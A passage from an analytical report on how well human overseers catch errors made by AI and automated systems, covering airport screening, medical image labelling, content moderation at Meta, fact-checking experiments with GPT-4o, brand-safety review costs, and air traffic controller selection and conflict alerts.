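| 2.9%, the rate of projected threats at Buser's airport | 21% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 11,000 |

A screener who has seen thousands of false alarms in a row has good reason to ignore the next one. CASRA therefore advises airports to give clear instructions when fewer than half of the marked bags contain explosives. For example, an airport could send every marked bag for a further check, whatever the screener thinks of it. This form of routing takes the decision away from a screener who has become reluctant to act because explosives are so rare.

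A detector's marks can also mislead screeners. In an experiment with 112 professional screeners and a simulated detector, the screeners missed more knives when the detector marked a harmless part of the bag instead of the knife. Mammogram readers in Taib's experiment also overlooked cancers that the AI had not marked.

The studies of training and of automated detection used different tests and different threats, so their gains can't be compared directly. In Evans's study, radiologists' detection rate was 18 percentage points lower when targets were rare, while a screener one standard deviation more skilled than average would catch about six percentage points more in covert tests. The tasks differ, but this rough comparison suggests that rarity can lower detection by more than good hiring and training raise it.

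### Labelling blood cells

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment on people who label images to train an AI. The 290 participants used DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. They looked for blasts, white blood cells that can be a sign of cancer. Blasts made up 20% of the images that needed labels.

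A third of the images each participant saw had known answers and were mixed in with the rest. Participants learned the right answer after each of these images, and the prizes depended on how they did on them. Blasts made up 20% of these images for some groups, as in the real work, and 50% for others. Some participants answered yes or no, while others moved a slider to give a probability.

When blasts made up 20% of the feedback images, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the other cells. Raising the share to 50% reduced misses and increased false alarms, although the real work had not changed. The feedback images work like the bursts of practice in Wolfe's experiments, but they continue throughout the work.

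Organisations often deal with unreliable reviewers by pooling several people's answers. With yes-or-no answers and 20% feedback, the pooled answers of nine people still missed 28% of the blasts. They would have missed between 17% and 27% if people's mistakes had been unrelated and every image equally hard.

Pooling judgments can even increase the share of errors missed. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students labelled the same kind of cells. When only 10% were blasts, the average student missed 51% of them, and the majority of seven students missed more. This can happen when each person misses more than half of the errors. If seven people miss errors independently, a majority vote lowers a 30% miss rate to 13% but raises a 60% miss rate to 71%. In the second case, flagging an item whenever at least one person objects would cut the miss rate to 3%, but a false-alarm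 rate of 3% per person would then become 19% for the group.

The most effective remedy was a correction by software. The researchers first adjusted each person's probabilities using that person's answers to the known images, then averaged nine people and adjusted the average in the same way:

corrected log-odds = α × (original log-odds) + β

α and β come from comparing people's answers with the truth on the known images. A positive β raises every probability, which corrects for people's tendency to underestimate how likely a blast is. With 20% feedback, this cut the miss rate to about 9%, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. In 1,000 images with 200 blasts, the pooled labels would miss 18 blasts instead of 56 and wrongly flag about 24 of the other 800 images.

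The second adjustment was essential, because after the first one alone, individuals missed 58% of the blasts and the pooled answers missed about 55%. The correction took participants no longer than giving a probability, and it worked without any change in the feedback. The tooling moves the criterion after people have answered, so they don't have to learn to be more suspicious.

Epping and colleagues then trained image classifiers on the labels. Classifiers trained on the pooled yes-or-no labels missed 24% of the blasts, and those trained on the corrected labels missed the fewest of any group with 20% feedback. When an organisation trains its next model on its overseers' corrections, money spent on overseers also improves that model. However, the new model also learns the errors that people routinely miss.

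The experiment covered one task, and a 20% rate is high compared with the rate of bombs in luggage or of errors by a good AI. The results suggest keeping two sets of known cases. The set used to measure performance should match the real error rate, while the set used to train people can contain many more errors.

### Why people may try less hard with a better AI

The prevalence effect can arise even in people who are trying their best, but a better AI may also give them less reason to try. In a field experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs and gave some of them recommendations from an AI, whose quality he varied at random. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the CVs, followed its recommendations more readily and judged the applicants less accurately than recruiters with the worse AI. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most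 of this effect. The result applies to AI that still makes plenty of mistakes, because people who blindly follow an AI that is almost never wrong will rarely make mistakes themselves.

Bastani and Cachon treat the problem as one of pay. In their model, keeping an overseer vigilant costs more as the AI becomes more reliable. As a simplified example, suppose a careful check takes $1 worth of the overseer's effort and catches 80% of errors, while a careless glance catches none. The employer sees only whether the final result was right. It can pay a bonus for right results but can't fine the overseer for wrong ones.

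If the AI errs in 10% of cases, care raises the chance of a right result by 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $12.50 to make care worthwhile for the overseer. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, care adds only 0.8 points, and the bonus must be at least $125. The employer pays the bonus on almost every case, because almost every result is right. Paying for care therefore makes sense for the employer only if a missed error costs more than about $150 at the 10% error rate, or about $15,600 at the 1% rate.

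Real overseers also care about doing their job well and keeping it, so the numbers make the problem look worse than it is. But when the AI is nearly always right, a good result is still almost no evidence that anyone checked it.

Employers can address this problem by seeding the queue with errors that look like real ones. If 5% of cases contain a planted error, the employer can pay $25 for each one caught. A careful overseer then earns an average of $1 per case and a careless one earns nothing, regardless of the AI's own error rate. The employer would also have to deduct something for false alarms, or overseers could collect the bonus by rejecting everything. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners according to their scores on projected threats.

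### When an update breaks what people have learned

Overseers learn where an AI tends to fail and check those cases most carefully. Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that a more accurate update to an AI can make a person and the AI perform worse together, because the new version may fail on cases where people have learned to trust it.

Suppose an old model makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, all on handwritten forms. The overseer knows this, checks those forms closely and catches 18. The new model makes ten errors, all on typed forms. The overseer still concentrates on handwritten forms and catches one error. Missed errors rise from two to nine, although the new model makes half as many errors.

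Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring an update's compatibility with the old version by checking whether the new model still gets right what the old one got right. They also proposed training models with a heavier penalty for new errors than for old ones, which may reduce accuracy somewhat. An organisation that rents its AI can't retrain it, but it can compare the two versions on past cases and show overseers where the new errors are. Unlike the prevalence effect, the loss from an update should shrink as people get to know the new model, provided they find out about its mistakes.

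### How much of a better model these effects cancel

Halving the AI's error rate does not reduce residual harm if the overseers' miss rate doubles. The better the overseers were to begin with, the smaller the drop in their catch rate needed to double their miss rate. The table shows missed errors in 100,000 cases when the AI's error rate falls from 2% to 1%.

| Catch rate before | Missed before | Missed after, same catch rate | Missed after, catch rate 10 points lower | Catch rate at which the whole gain disappears |
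|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 800 | 400 | 500 | 20% |
| 80% | 400 | 200 | 300 | 60% |
| 90% | 200 | 100 | 200 | 80% |
| 95% | 100 | 50 | 150 | 90% |

A given drop in detection rate increases missed errors proportionally more when overseers are excellent. If overseers who caught 95% of errors with the old model catch only 85% with a better one, the share they miss triples from 5% to 15%. More errors then get through than before, unless the better model makes at least two-thirds fewer.

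The prevalence experiments suggest a smaller loss than that. In Wolfe's 2005 experiment, the miss rate quadrupled when targets became 50 times rarer. If it grew by the same proportion each time target frequency halved, each halving raised it by about 28%. Halving an AI's error rate would then reduce missed errors by 36% instead of 50%, so rarity would cancel a little over a quarter of the gain. The mammogram figures imply that it would cancel about 18% of the gain, if roughly 1% of the mammograms in the clinic showed cancer. Both estimates apply a comparison between very common and very rare targets to a much smaller change, and fewer false alarms offset part of the loss.

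Lost effort and unfamiliar errors can do more damage because they have no such natural limit. If overseers who caught 60% of errors stop checking when the error rate falls from 2% to 1%, missed errors rise from 800 to 1,000 per 100,000 cases. But a new model that errs in fewer than 0.8% of cases would let through fewer errors than the old AI and its overseers did together, even if nobody checked it.

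A better model may also attract more work. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that in fields where anyone can submit material, such as patent applications and court filings, AI lets human reviewers' workload grow faster than their number. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. The argument is theoretical, and it doesn't apply to a hospital or an airport whose caseload depends on patients or passengers. Where it does apply, the number of cases in the residual-harm formula rises with the model's accuracy, and halving the error rate doesn't reduce harm once the volume has doubled.

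## Content moderation and fact-checking

Content moderators decide whether posts, adverts and accounts break a platform's rules, and whether to remove them. They can check only a tiny share of what people post. Users of Facebook and Instagram produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content every three months, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Software therefore scans posts, removes some and sends others to moderators, who also handle complaints and appeals. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, which owns both platforms, has long paid companies such as Accenture to supply moderators.

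Fact-checkers do a similar job to moderators but judge whether a statement is true. Many statements are already known to be true or false, so researchers can measure what a person adds to an AI more precisely in fact-checking than in moderation.

### How Meta counts its mistakes

Meta audits its removals by drawing a sample and having people judge the posts again. Sometimes two people label the same post, and a third decides if they disagree. The result is

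enforcement precision = correct removals ÷ all removals

In the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Particle's *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* puts wrongful removals that quarter at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. In the first half of 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

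Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the count of wrongful removals combines mistakes by software and human reviewers. The count therefore doesn't show how many of the software's errors the reviewers catch.

Precision also doesn't count the harmful posts that stay up. Meta tracks those through prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to content that breaks the rules. Both numbers matter because a platform can make fewer wrongful removals by removing less. In January 2025, Meta began allowing more speech, and by its second-quarter report it had cut enforcement mistakes in the US by more than 75% (Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025)). Social Media Today raises this objection to Meta's result and notes that Meta's systems now find a smaller share of bullying before users report it. In signal detection terms, Meta may have changed its criterion without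 getting better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones.

People and AI systems also disagree about what the rules should forbid. Researchers at the Annenberg School for Communication gave several AI systems sentences that praised a group but used a slur for its members. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a moderation tool from Mistral treated the slur as harmful regardless of context, while other systems gave more weight to the positive sentiment. Whether an overseer should overrule such a decision depends on the platform's policy.

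### When to ask a person

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how to divide fact-checking between people and GPT-4o without internet access. The statements were based on Wikipedia, and 65.4% were true. The researchers adjusted the AI's probabilities so that, for example, 70% of the statements it gave a 70% chance of being true were true.

In the first stage, 1,501 American adults judged 30 statements each. They saw the AI's probability, could search the web, and used a slider to give their own probability that the statement was true. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of winning another $20. They learned the right answer after each statement.

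The researchers used these answers to estimate V(x), the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing that the AI gives it a probability x of being true. If the AI decides alone, it calls the statement true when x is above 50% and false when x is below. It is then right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. This gives a simple routing rule:

ask a person if V(x) > the larger of x and 1 − x

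People did better than the AI only when its probability was between 33% and 69%. The table applies the rule to a made-up batch of 1,000 statements, using the experiment's estimates of V(x) at three points.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Statements | V(x) | Right if the AI decides | Right if a person decides | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 200 | 73% | 152 | 146 | AI |
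| 57% | 300 | 64% | 171 | 192 | Person |
| 81% | 500 | 79% | 405 | 395 | AI |
| Total | 1,000 | | 728 | 733 | 749 with routing |

Routing gets the most answers right, even though people check only 300 statements. The rule doesn't account for the time they spend. At 47 seconds a statement, the average in the first stage, they would spend about 11 minutes on each additional correct answer. An organisation that found this too long would send people only the statements closest to 50%, where they add the most correct answers.

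The method assumes that V(x) stays the same when the organisation changes which cases it automates or how much it tells people about the AI's opinion. To test this, the researchers recruited 2,000 new participants and had each judge eight statements under each of five arrangements. They had specified all five in advance in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024).

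| Arrangement | Correct | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities (low, middling or high) | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides the confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
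| AI decides the confident cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Letting it decide the cases it was confident about worked better than having people decide every case, and took less than half the time. Showing people its probability in the remaining cases added 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. A probability near 50% contains little information, so people lose little by not seeing it. The best way to route chest X-rays also mostly had either the AI or the radiologist decide alone.

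All five results were within 1.6 points of the first-stage predictions. This is some reassurance for organisations worried that people will judge differently when they receive only the hard cases. The largest prediction error was for people without the AI, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also slightly easier for people.

### Overconfidence and what a course should teach

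People who saw the AI's probability in the first stage were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the AI itself. They did better than the AI on statements it was unsure about, but worse on the others because they gave its confident answers too little weight.

Participants also tried less when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave a probability of 50%. This did little harm here, unlike in the experiment with recruiters. The researchers estimate that seeing the AI's probability made people's own judgement 2.7 points less accurate on statements that the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true, and hardly affected it on the rest.

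Overconfidence did more damage. People were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true. In a simple model like the one for the radiologists, people gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's a weight of 0.8, when both should have been 1. The fact-checkers mainly gave their own evidence too much weight, whereas the radiologists' main error was undervaluing the AI.

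Suppose true and false statements are equally common. A person estimates from their own research that a statement has a 70% chance of being true, and the AI estimates 25%.

| Weights | Final probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal (own evidence 1, AI 1) | 44% | False |
| Typical participant (1.6 and 0.8) | 62% | True |
| After learning to give the AI full weight (1.6 and 1) | 56% | True |
| After learning not to overrate their own evidence (1 and 0.8) | 49% | False |

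Using a more flexible model, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, correcting neglect of the AI by 0.1, and perfect weighting by 2.2. Training for people like these should therefore show them how often they are wrong when they feel sure. Telling them to trust the AI more would achieve very little. The opposite may be true for professionals who know their own limits but distrust advice, so an employer would need to find out which mistake its overseers make before choosing a course.

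The experiment did not test any training. Participants learned the right answer after every statement and were still overconfident, so a training course would probably have to do more than reveal the answers. It might, for example, keep a separate score for the answers each person felt certain about.

Selecting more accurate people could help about as much as perfect weighting. The researchers divided the first-stage participants into a better and a worse half by their accuracy on their first 15 statements, and used the other 15 to predict how each half would do. If people decided every case and saw one of the three probabilities, the better half would get 75.7% right and the worse half 71.6%. Hiring only people like the better half would raise average accuracy by about two points. If the AI decided the confident cases, the gain would be little more than one point, because fewer answers would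 depend on people.

An easier option is to exaggerate the AI's confidence to make up for the little weight people give it. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this would raise accuracy to 74.7% if people took the exaggerated figures at face value. Once people learned what the figures meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the result with unexaggerated figures.

### What happens when the model improves

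Because V(x) describes people, the researchers could predict how those people would work with a newer AI without repeating the experiment. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements and let it search the web. In the table, the accuracy of the AI alone was measured from its answers, and the other accuracy figures are predictions.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
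| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides the confident cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people decide in that arrangement | 45.5% | 13.9% |

This is one of the few cases where improving the AI and training people can be compared on the same task. Upgrading the AI adds 13 points if it decides alone and about nine if people make every decision. Teaching people to weigh the evidence perfectly would have added only 2.2 points with the old model.

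The upgrade also makes each human review less useful. With GPT-4o, people produce about one additional correct answer for every 20 statements they check, compared with one for every 35 to 45 with Sol.

If the law or the organisation's policy requires a person to make every decision, training becomes more valuable with the better model. People who see Sol's probability would do 3.4 points worse than Sol alone, so learning to use its answers properly would gain them at least 3.4 points, compared with about two for GPT-4o. But if the organisation may automate the confident cases, routing provides this gain without any training.

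The predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. Sol may also be more accurate than the table suggests. The researchers examined 20 of its apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. If that share is typical, Sol's real error rate is closer to 5% than 14%. The participants were members of the public judging politically neutral statements, so professional moderators judging inflammatory posts might add more.

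### Showing raters evidence instead of a verdict

People who check an AI's work can get help beyond a probability. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, compared several kinds of help for raters who judged whether sentences written by Google's chatbot Gemini were accurate. The test used 1,918 sentences from replies to real users. The majority view of three specially trained fact-checkers counted as the right answer for each sentence.

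The researchers built an AI checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters recruited online.

On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3% of the time. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

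They then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's output. The table shows how individual raters did on the 280 difficult sentences. The figure marked "about" can be calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | All sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
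| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last column is effectively the catch rate. Adding the reasoning and verdict made raters much more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers. By a rough calculation, the quotations raised d′ by 0.3, while the full output raised it by only 0.1 and mostly made raters more willing to agree with the AI. The quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy.

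Showing raters only the AI's verdict and a confidence score also caused over-reliance. Showing them two opposing AI arguments, one for each verdict, didn't cause over-reliance, but it didn't help either. Raters may have ignored the arguments because there was so much to read.

Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still relied on the AI too much. Among raters who worked without the AI's help, those offered the bonus did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1% compared with 61.4%), but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

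Practice helped about as much as the quotations did. In a later round with many of the same raters, unaided accuracy on the difficult sentences was 74.1%, up from 67.3%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with a confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The round was not designed to test training, and the better raters may have been more likely to return. But the results suggest a tool that helps beginners can make experienced overseers less accurate, so an organisation should retest the tool as its overseers improve.

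Only the difficult sentences, 15% of the total, were routed to raters, so improving accuracy on them by seven points adds about one point to the accuracy of the whole system. The best result, 91.3%, came from combining the AI with a majority vote of raters who saw the quotations. Some of those raters had taken part before, so practice may have contributed.

### The price of a human review

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost and accuracy of people and AI models on brand safety, which means keeping adverts away from videos the advertiser considers unsuitable. The comparison used 1,500 videos in three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and war; and children's content. The reviewers labelled 823 videos as belonging in their category and 677 as not belonging. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of unsuitable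 videos found, and a perfect score is 1. The last two columns are estimates from the paper's results for each category.

| Reviewer | F1 | Total cost | Unsuitable videos missed | Suitable videos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | $974 | 25 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.91 | $56 | 19 | 154 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.91 | $28 | 39 | 117 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.88 | $25 | 125 | 58 |
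| GPT-4o | 0.87 | $419 | 143 | 47 |

All the authors work for Zefr, a company that sells brand-safety services and so has an interest in the result. Zefr's own reviewers supplied the labels treated as correct, and a senior colleague measured their accuracy by checking a sample. This setup probably overstates how accurate the reviewers are. The models are now old, and the researchers did not train them for the task.

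The 40x figure in The Register's *Humans make better content cops than AI, but cost 40x more* (2025) comes from comparing people with the cheapest model, which missed five times as many unsuitable videos as they did. Gemini 2.0 Flash missed slightly fewer than people did, at about a seventeenth of the cost. Its weakness was false alarms, which human reviewers can correct.

Levi and colleagues therefore suggest using AI as a first filter. At the rates in the table, if 20 of 1,000 videos were unsuitable, Gemini 2.0 Flash would flag about 240 videos, and people would check only those. The total cost would be about $195, compared with $650 if people checked every video. The share of unsuitable videos missed would rise from 3% to about 5%, because both the AI and the person would have to recognise each one. The human check would cost roughly 70 cents for each false alarm it corrected.

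Human review has a cost beyond wages, since Levi and colleagues point to research showing that disturbing content damages moderators' well-being. The filter cuts moderators' hours but barely reduces the number of disturbing videos they see, because it passes nearly all of those on. In the example, the share of unsuitable videos in a moderator's queue rises from 2% to 8%. If watching each one does $5 worth of harm, that adds about $100 to the cost of either arrangement. The only way to avoid this harm would be to let the AI decide the disturbing cases alone.

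### Fewer moderators and more reliance on auditors

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside moderation companies over the next few years and use more advanced AI instead. It plans to have AI take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content. People will still make the highest-stakes decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

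EMARKETER's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI* cites a June Financial Times report that AI would replace more than 90% of Meta's human reviewers for certain types of content by the end of 2026. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), Meta had already replaced about half of its human moderation with AI.

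Meta says that in early tests its new AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. This would mean the AI is better at telling violations from harmless posts, not just removing more posts. But the result covers only one type of content, and Meta doesn't explain in its announcement how it identified mistakes.

As AI makes more of the decisions, Meta depends more on the people who label the audit samples. Suppose they mislabel 5% of correct removals and 5% of wrong ones. A measured precision of 91% would then mean a true precision of nearly 96%, and about half of the removals they labelled wrong would have been correct. If three people labelled every removal and made unrelated mistakes, the majority label would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

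Training these labellers can change the results. At the end of 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work. If the new labels are right, the old ones missed about a third of the violations. The improvement gave Meta a better idea of how much its systems were missing, although it did not itself remove any posts.

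Meta has also said that it will use AI to help measure prevalence. In the first half of 2026, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to its use of large language models in enforcement. If the AI that audits posts misses the same kinds of violations as the AI that removes them, some violations will stay on the platform without being counted. Human labellers who don't see the AI's labels could find them.

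## Air traffic control: choosing and training controllers, and automating their warnings

Air traffic controllers give pilots instructions by radio and keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic course for British trainees, where the minimum is 5 nautical miles sideways or 1,000 feet vertically. Instructors expect trainees to make aircraft safe without relying on a later correction. If two flight paths cross, for example, the trainee clears the lower aircraft to climb only to 1,000 feet below the other, so that the two stay apart even if the radio fails or a pilot is slow to respond.

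Three kinds of automation help with this work:

- Conflict alerts on the ground project radar tracks forward by a minute or two and warn the controller if two aircraft are about to come too close.
- Collision avoidance in the cockpit, called TCAS, works independently of the ground. It warns the pilots about nearby aircraft and, if the danger grows, commands one crew to climb and the other to descend.
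- Decision aids look further ahead, often by ten minutes or more, and show the controller possible conflicts. According to Carvell and colleagues, the tools in use predict flight paths but don't suggest what to do about them.

In the earlier cases, a person mostly checked a machine's answer. In air traffic control, the controller makes the decisions and software checks them. But controllers become overseers of the software when they rely on it to find conflicts or have to judge whether a warning is genuine.

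### What the entry test predicts

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, tests applicants with no experience of the job on abilities including memory, spatial reasoning, planning and decision-making. To validate the test, the FAA compared the scores of 1,380 working controllers with their supervisors' assessments, and the scores of 620 students with their final exam results at its training academy, according to the National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025). But it had not checked whether people with high scores went on to become certified controllers, partly because its hiring and training databases had no common way to identify a person.

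For *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) linked the databases itself to follow 9,107 people who had applied between 2017 and 2022 and received a provisional job offer. Of those who scored 85 or more, 29% were certified or still in training at the end of the follow-up, compared with 9% of those who scored from 80 to 84.9.

This makes the test look more powerful than it is, because most of the gap opened before training began. Only 20% of the lower-scoring group ever started at the academy, compared with 49% of the others. They more often dropped out during medical and security screening, and many who passed it never started. The FAA may simply have called them last. The fairer comparison starts on the first day at the academy:

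| Test score | Started at the academy | Finished the academy | Certified or still training at a facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–84.9 | 307 | 57% | 45% |
| 85–89.9 | 1,305 | 64% | 56% |
| 90–94.9 | 1,159 | 65% | 56% |
| 95–99.9 | 621 | 71% | 61% |
| 100 | 522 | 71% | 64% |

The test predicts success, but people with a perfect score are only eight percentage points more likely to succeed than people who scored in the high 80s. The test is probably more useful at the low end of the scale, but the table can't show this. The FAA rejected about a third of the people who took the test, and nobody knows how many of them would have failed.

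Previous exposure to the job predicts success about as well as a perfect score does. Of the academy entrants who had attended a college programme in air traffic control, 65% were certified or still in training, compared with 55% of other entrants. Recruits who had already worked as controllers, mostly in the military, did better still. The National Academies put their certification rate at 81%, but there are too few of them to fill the vacancies.

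All these figures measure who finishes training. They don't show whether controllers with higher scores let fewer dangerous situations develop, or notice more often when the software has missed one.

### Failure rates and time to certification

Recruits spend a few months at the academy in Oklahoma City and then train at the facility where they will work, first in classrooms and simulators and later with live traffic under an experienced controller. GAO reports that the process takes two to six years from application to certification.

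The academy's failure rate was 7% for recruits hired in 2010, 41% for those hired in 2017 and 26% for those hired in 2024, according to the National Academies. The share of recruits who certified fell from 81% of those hired in 2010 to 61% of those hired in 2019, though a few of the 2019 group were still in training. At the en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, training time rose from 3.1 to 4.3 years.

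The National Academies called for an effort to find the root cause of the failures. Larger classes tend to have more failures, though not always. In February 2026 the Transportation Department's inspector general announced a review of the failures, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *US watchdog to review high failure rate in FAA air traffic control*. The FAA doesn't expect a quick improvement. Its plan, *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, projects 743 losses at the academy in a year with 2,200 new recruits, and another 208 among trainees at facilities.

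The academy also serves as a selection test, and a much more realistic one than the entry test, so a high failure rate there isn't entirely wasteful. But it is an expensive way to find out that someone can't do the job. Instructors are also scarce. Nearly all those at the academy are retired controllers, and only current controllers can supervise trainees handling live traffic, so that supervision takes up the time of controllers the facility is already short of.

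The FAA reports that tower simulators shorten training by 27%, and it is installing them at 117 facilities. At the less complex facilities, where certification takes about 2.1 years, a 27% reduction would save nearly seven months. But the FAA's figure doesn't come from a randomised comparison, and tower simulators do little to shorten training at the en route centres, where most of the slowdown happened.

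### What a certified controller costs

The FAA asked for $95.4 million to bring in 2,300 trainees, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Hiring 2,300 Air Traffic Controllers in Budget Request* (2026). That is about $41,500 each, which can't be the full cost, since trainees draw a salary for years and take up their instructors' time. The last row of the table therefore adds an assumed $200,000 for each academy graduate who goes on to train at a facility. The success rates come from GAO and count everyone still in training as a future controller, so the true costs are somewhat higher.

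| Recruits' test scores | 80–84.9 | 85 and over | 95 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academy places per certified controller | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Cost per controller, hiring request only | $93,000 | $71,000 | $66,000 |
| Cost per controller, with assumed facility training | $350,000 | $300,000 | $294,000 |

Refusing people who score below 85 is worthwhile, because each controller from that group costs $50,000 more. Raising the minimum score to 95 would save only about another $6,000 per controller. If 41% of the people tested scored 85 or more, as in 2024, the FAA would have to test about 25,000 people instead of 8,500 to certify 1,000 controllers. The higher minimum would pay for itself only if finding and testing each additional person cost less than about $365.

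If the academy is full, as the FAA says it will be, the number of controllers produced per 1,000 places matters most. Recruits who score 85 or more produce 582, and those who score 95 or more produce 624. Better teaching could bring a larger gain. If it cut losses at the academy from 34% to 24%, and the additional graduates did as well as the others at their facilities, 1,000 places would produce about 87 more controllers. The gain would be real only if the academy kept its standards, because weak students who passed would fail later, at a facility or while handling live traffic.

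Keeping certified controllers may be cheaper than either. The FAA spent about $12.3 million on bonuses for almost 400 controllers and supervisors who could have retired, or roughly $31,000 each. Some would have stayed without the bonus, though the FAA credits it with retaining all of them. If only a quarter would otherwise have left, each one retained cost about $123,000. The FAA would also have to pay again to keep them longer.

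The FAA also plans to use scheduling software to have controllers spend more of each shift handling traffic while limiting their fatigue. They now handle traffic for an average of four hours of an eight-hour shift, and the FAA calculates that five would be enough to meet its staffing targets without training anyone. But the extra hour would come out of the time they spend away from traffic, and tired controllers are worse at catching mistakes by pilots and software.

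### Alerts that miss and alerts that cry wolf

Two well-known studies examined how controllers respond when conflict-detection software makes mistakes. In 2005 the psychologists Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman published two experiments in which experienced controllers handled simulated traffic, with and without an aid that pointed out future conflicts. In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and controllers detected conflicts better with it and found the work less demanding.

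In the second, the aid failed to point out one conflict. Controllers were more likely to notice it when working without the aid. Eye-tracking suggested that those who missed it had been looking at the radar less. Readers in the mammography experiment likewise overlooked cancers that the AI hadn't marked. One staged failure per person is too little to show how often this happens at work, but it does show that it can happen to experienced professionals.

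False alerts were less harmful than expected. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) analysed radar recordings around 495 conflict alerts at US en route centres. About 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. If false alerts lead controllers to ignore true ones, controllers at the centres with the most false alerts should have responded more slowly or missed real conflicts more often.

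They were neither. Controllers at those centres left more alerts unanswered, but those were not true alerts. The controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

A controller can check an alert in seconds by looking at the two aircraft on the radar, and has usually been watching them already. An airport screener can't check a possible explosive so easily, and may see thousands of false alarms for each real one. People also tolerate warnings that are wrong half the time more easily than warnings that are nearly always wrong. But Wickens's study was observational, and centres with more false alerts could have differed in other ways.

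False alerts can also do harm by leading managers to turn a system off. Before a Korean Air jet hit a hill on its approach to Guam in 1997, killing 228 people, the FAA had restricted the software that warns controllers about low-flying aircraft because it produced too many nuisance alerts. More controller training would not have restored the missing warning, but an algorithm with fewer false alerts would have given the FAA less reason to restrict the software.

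### Practising with automation that fails

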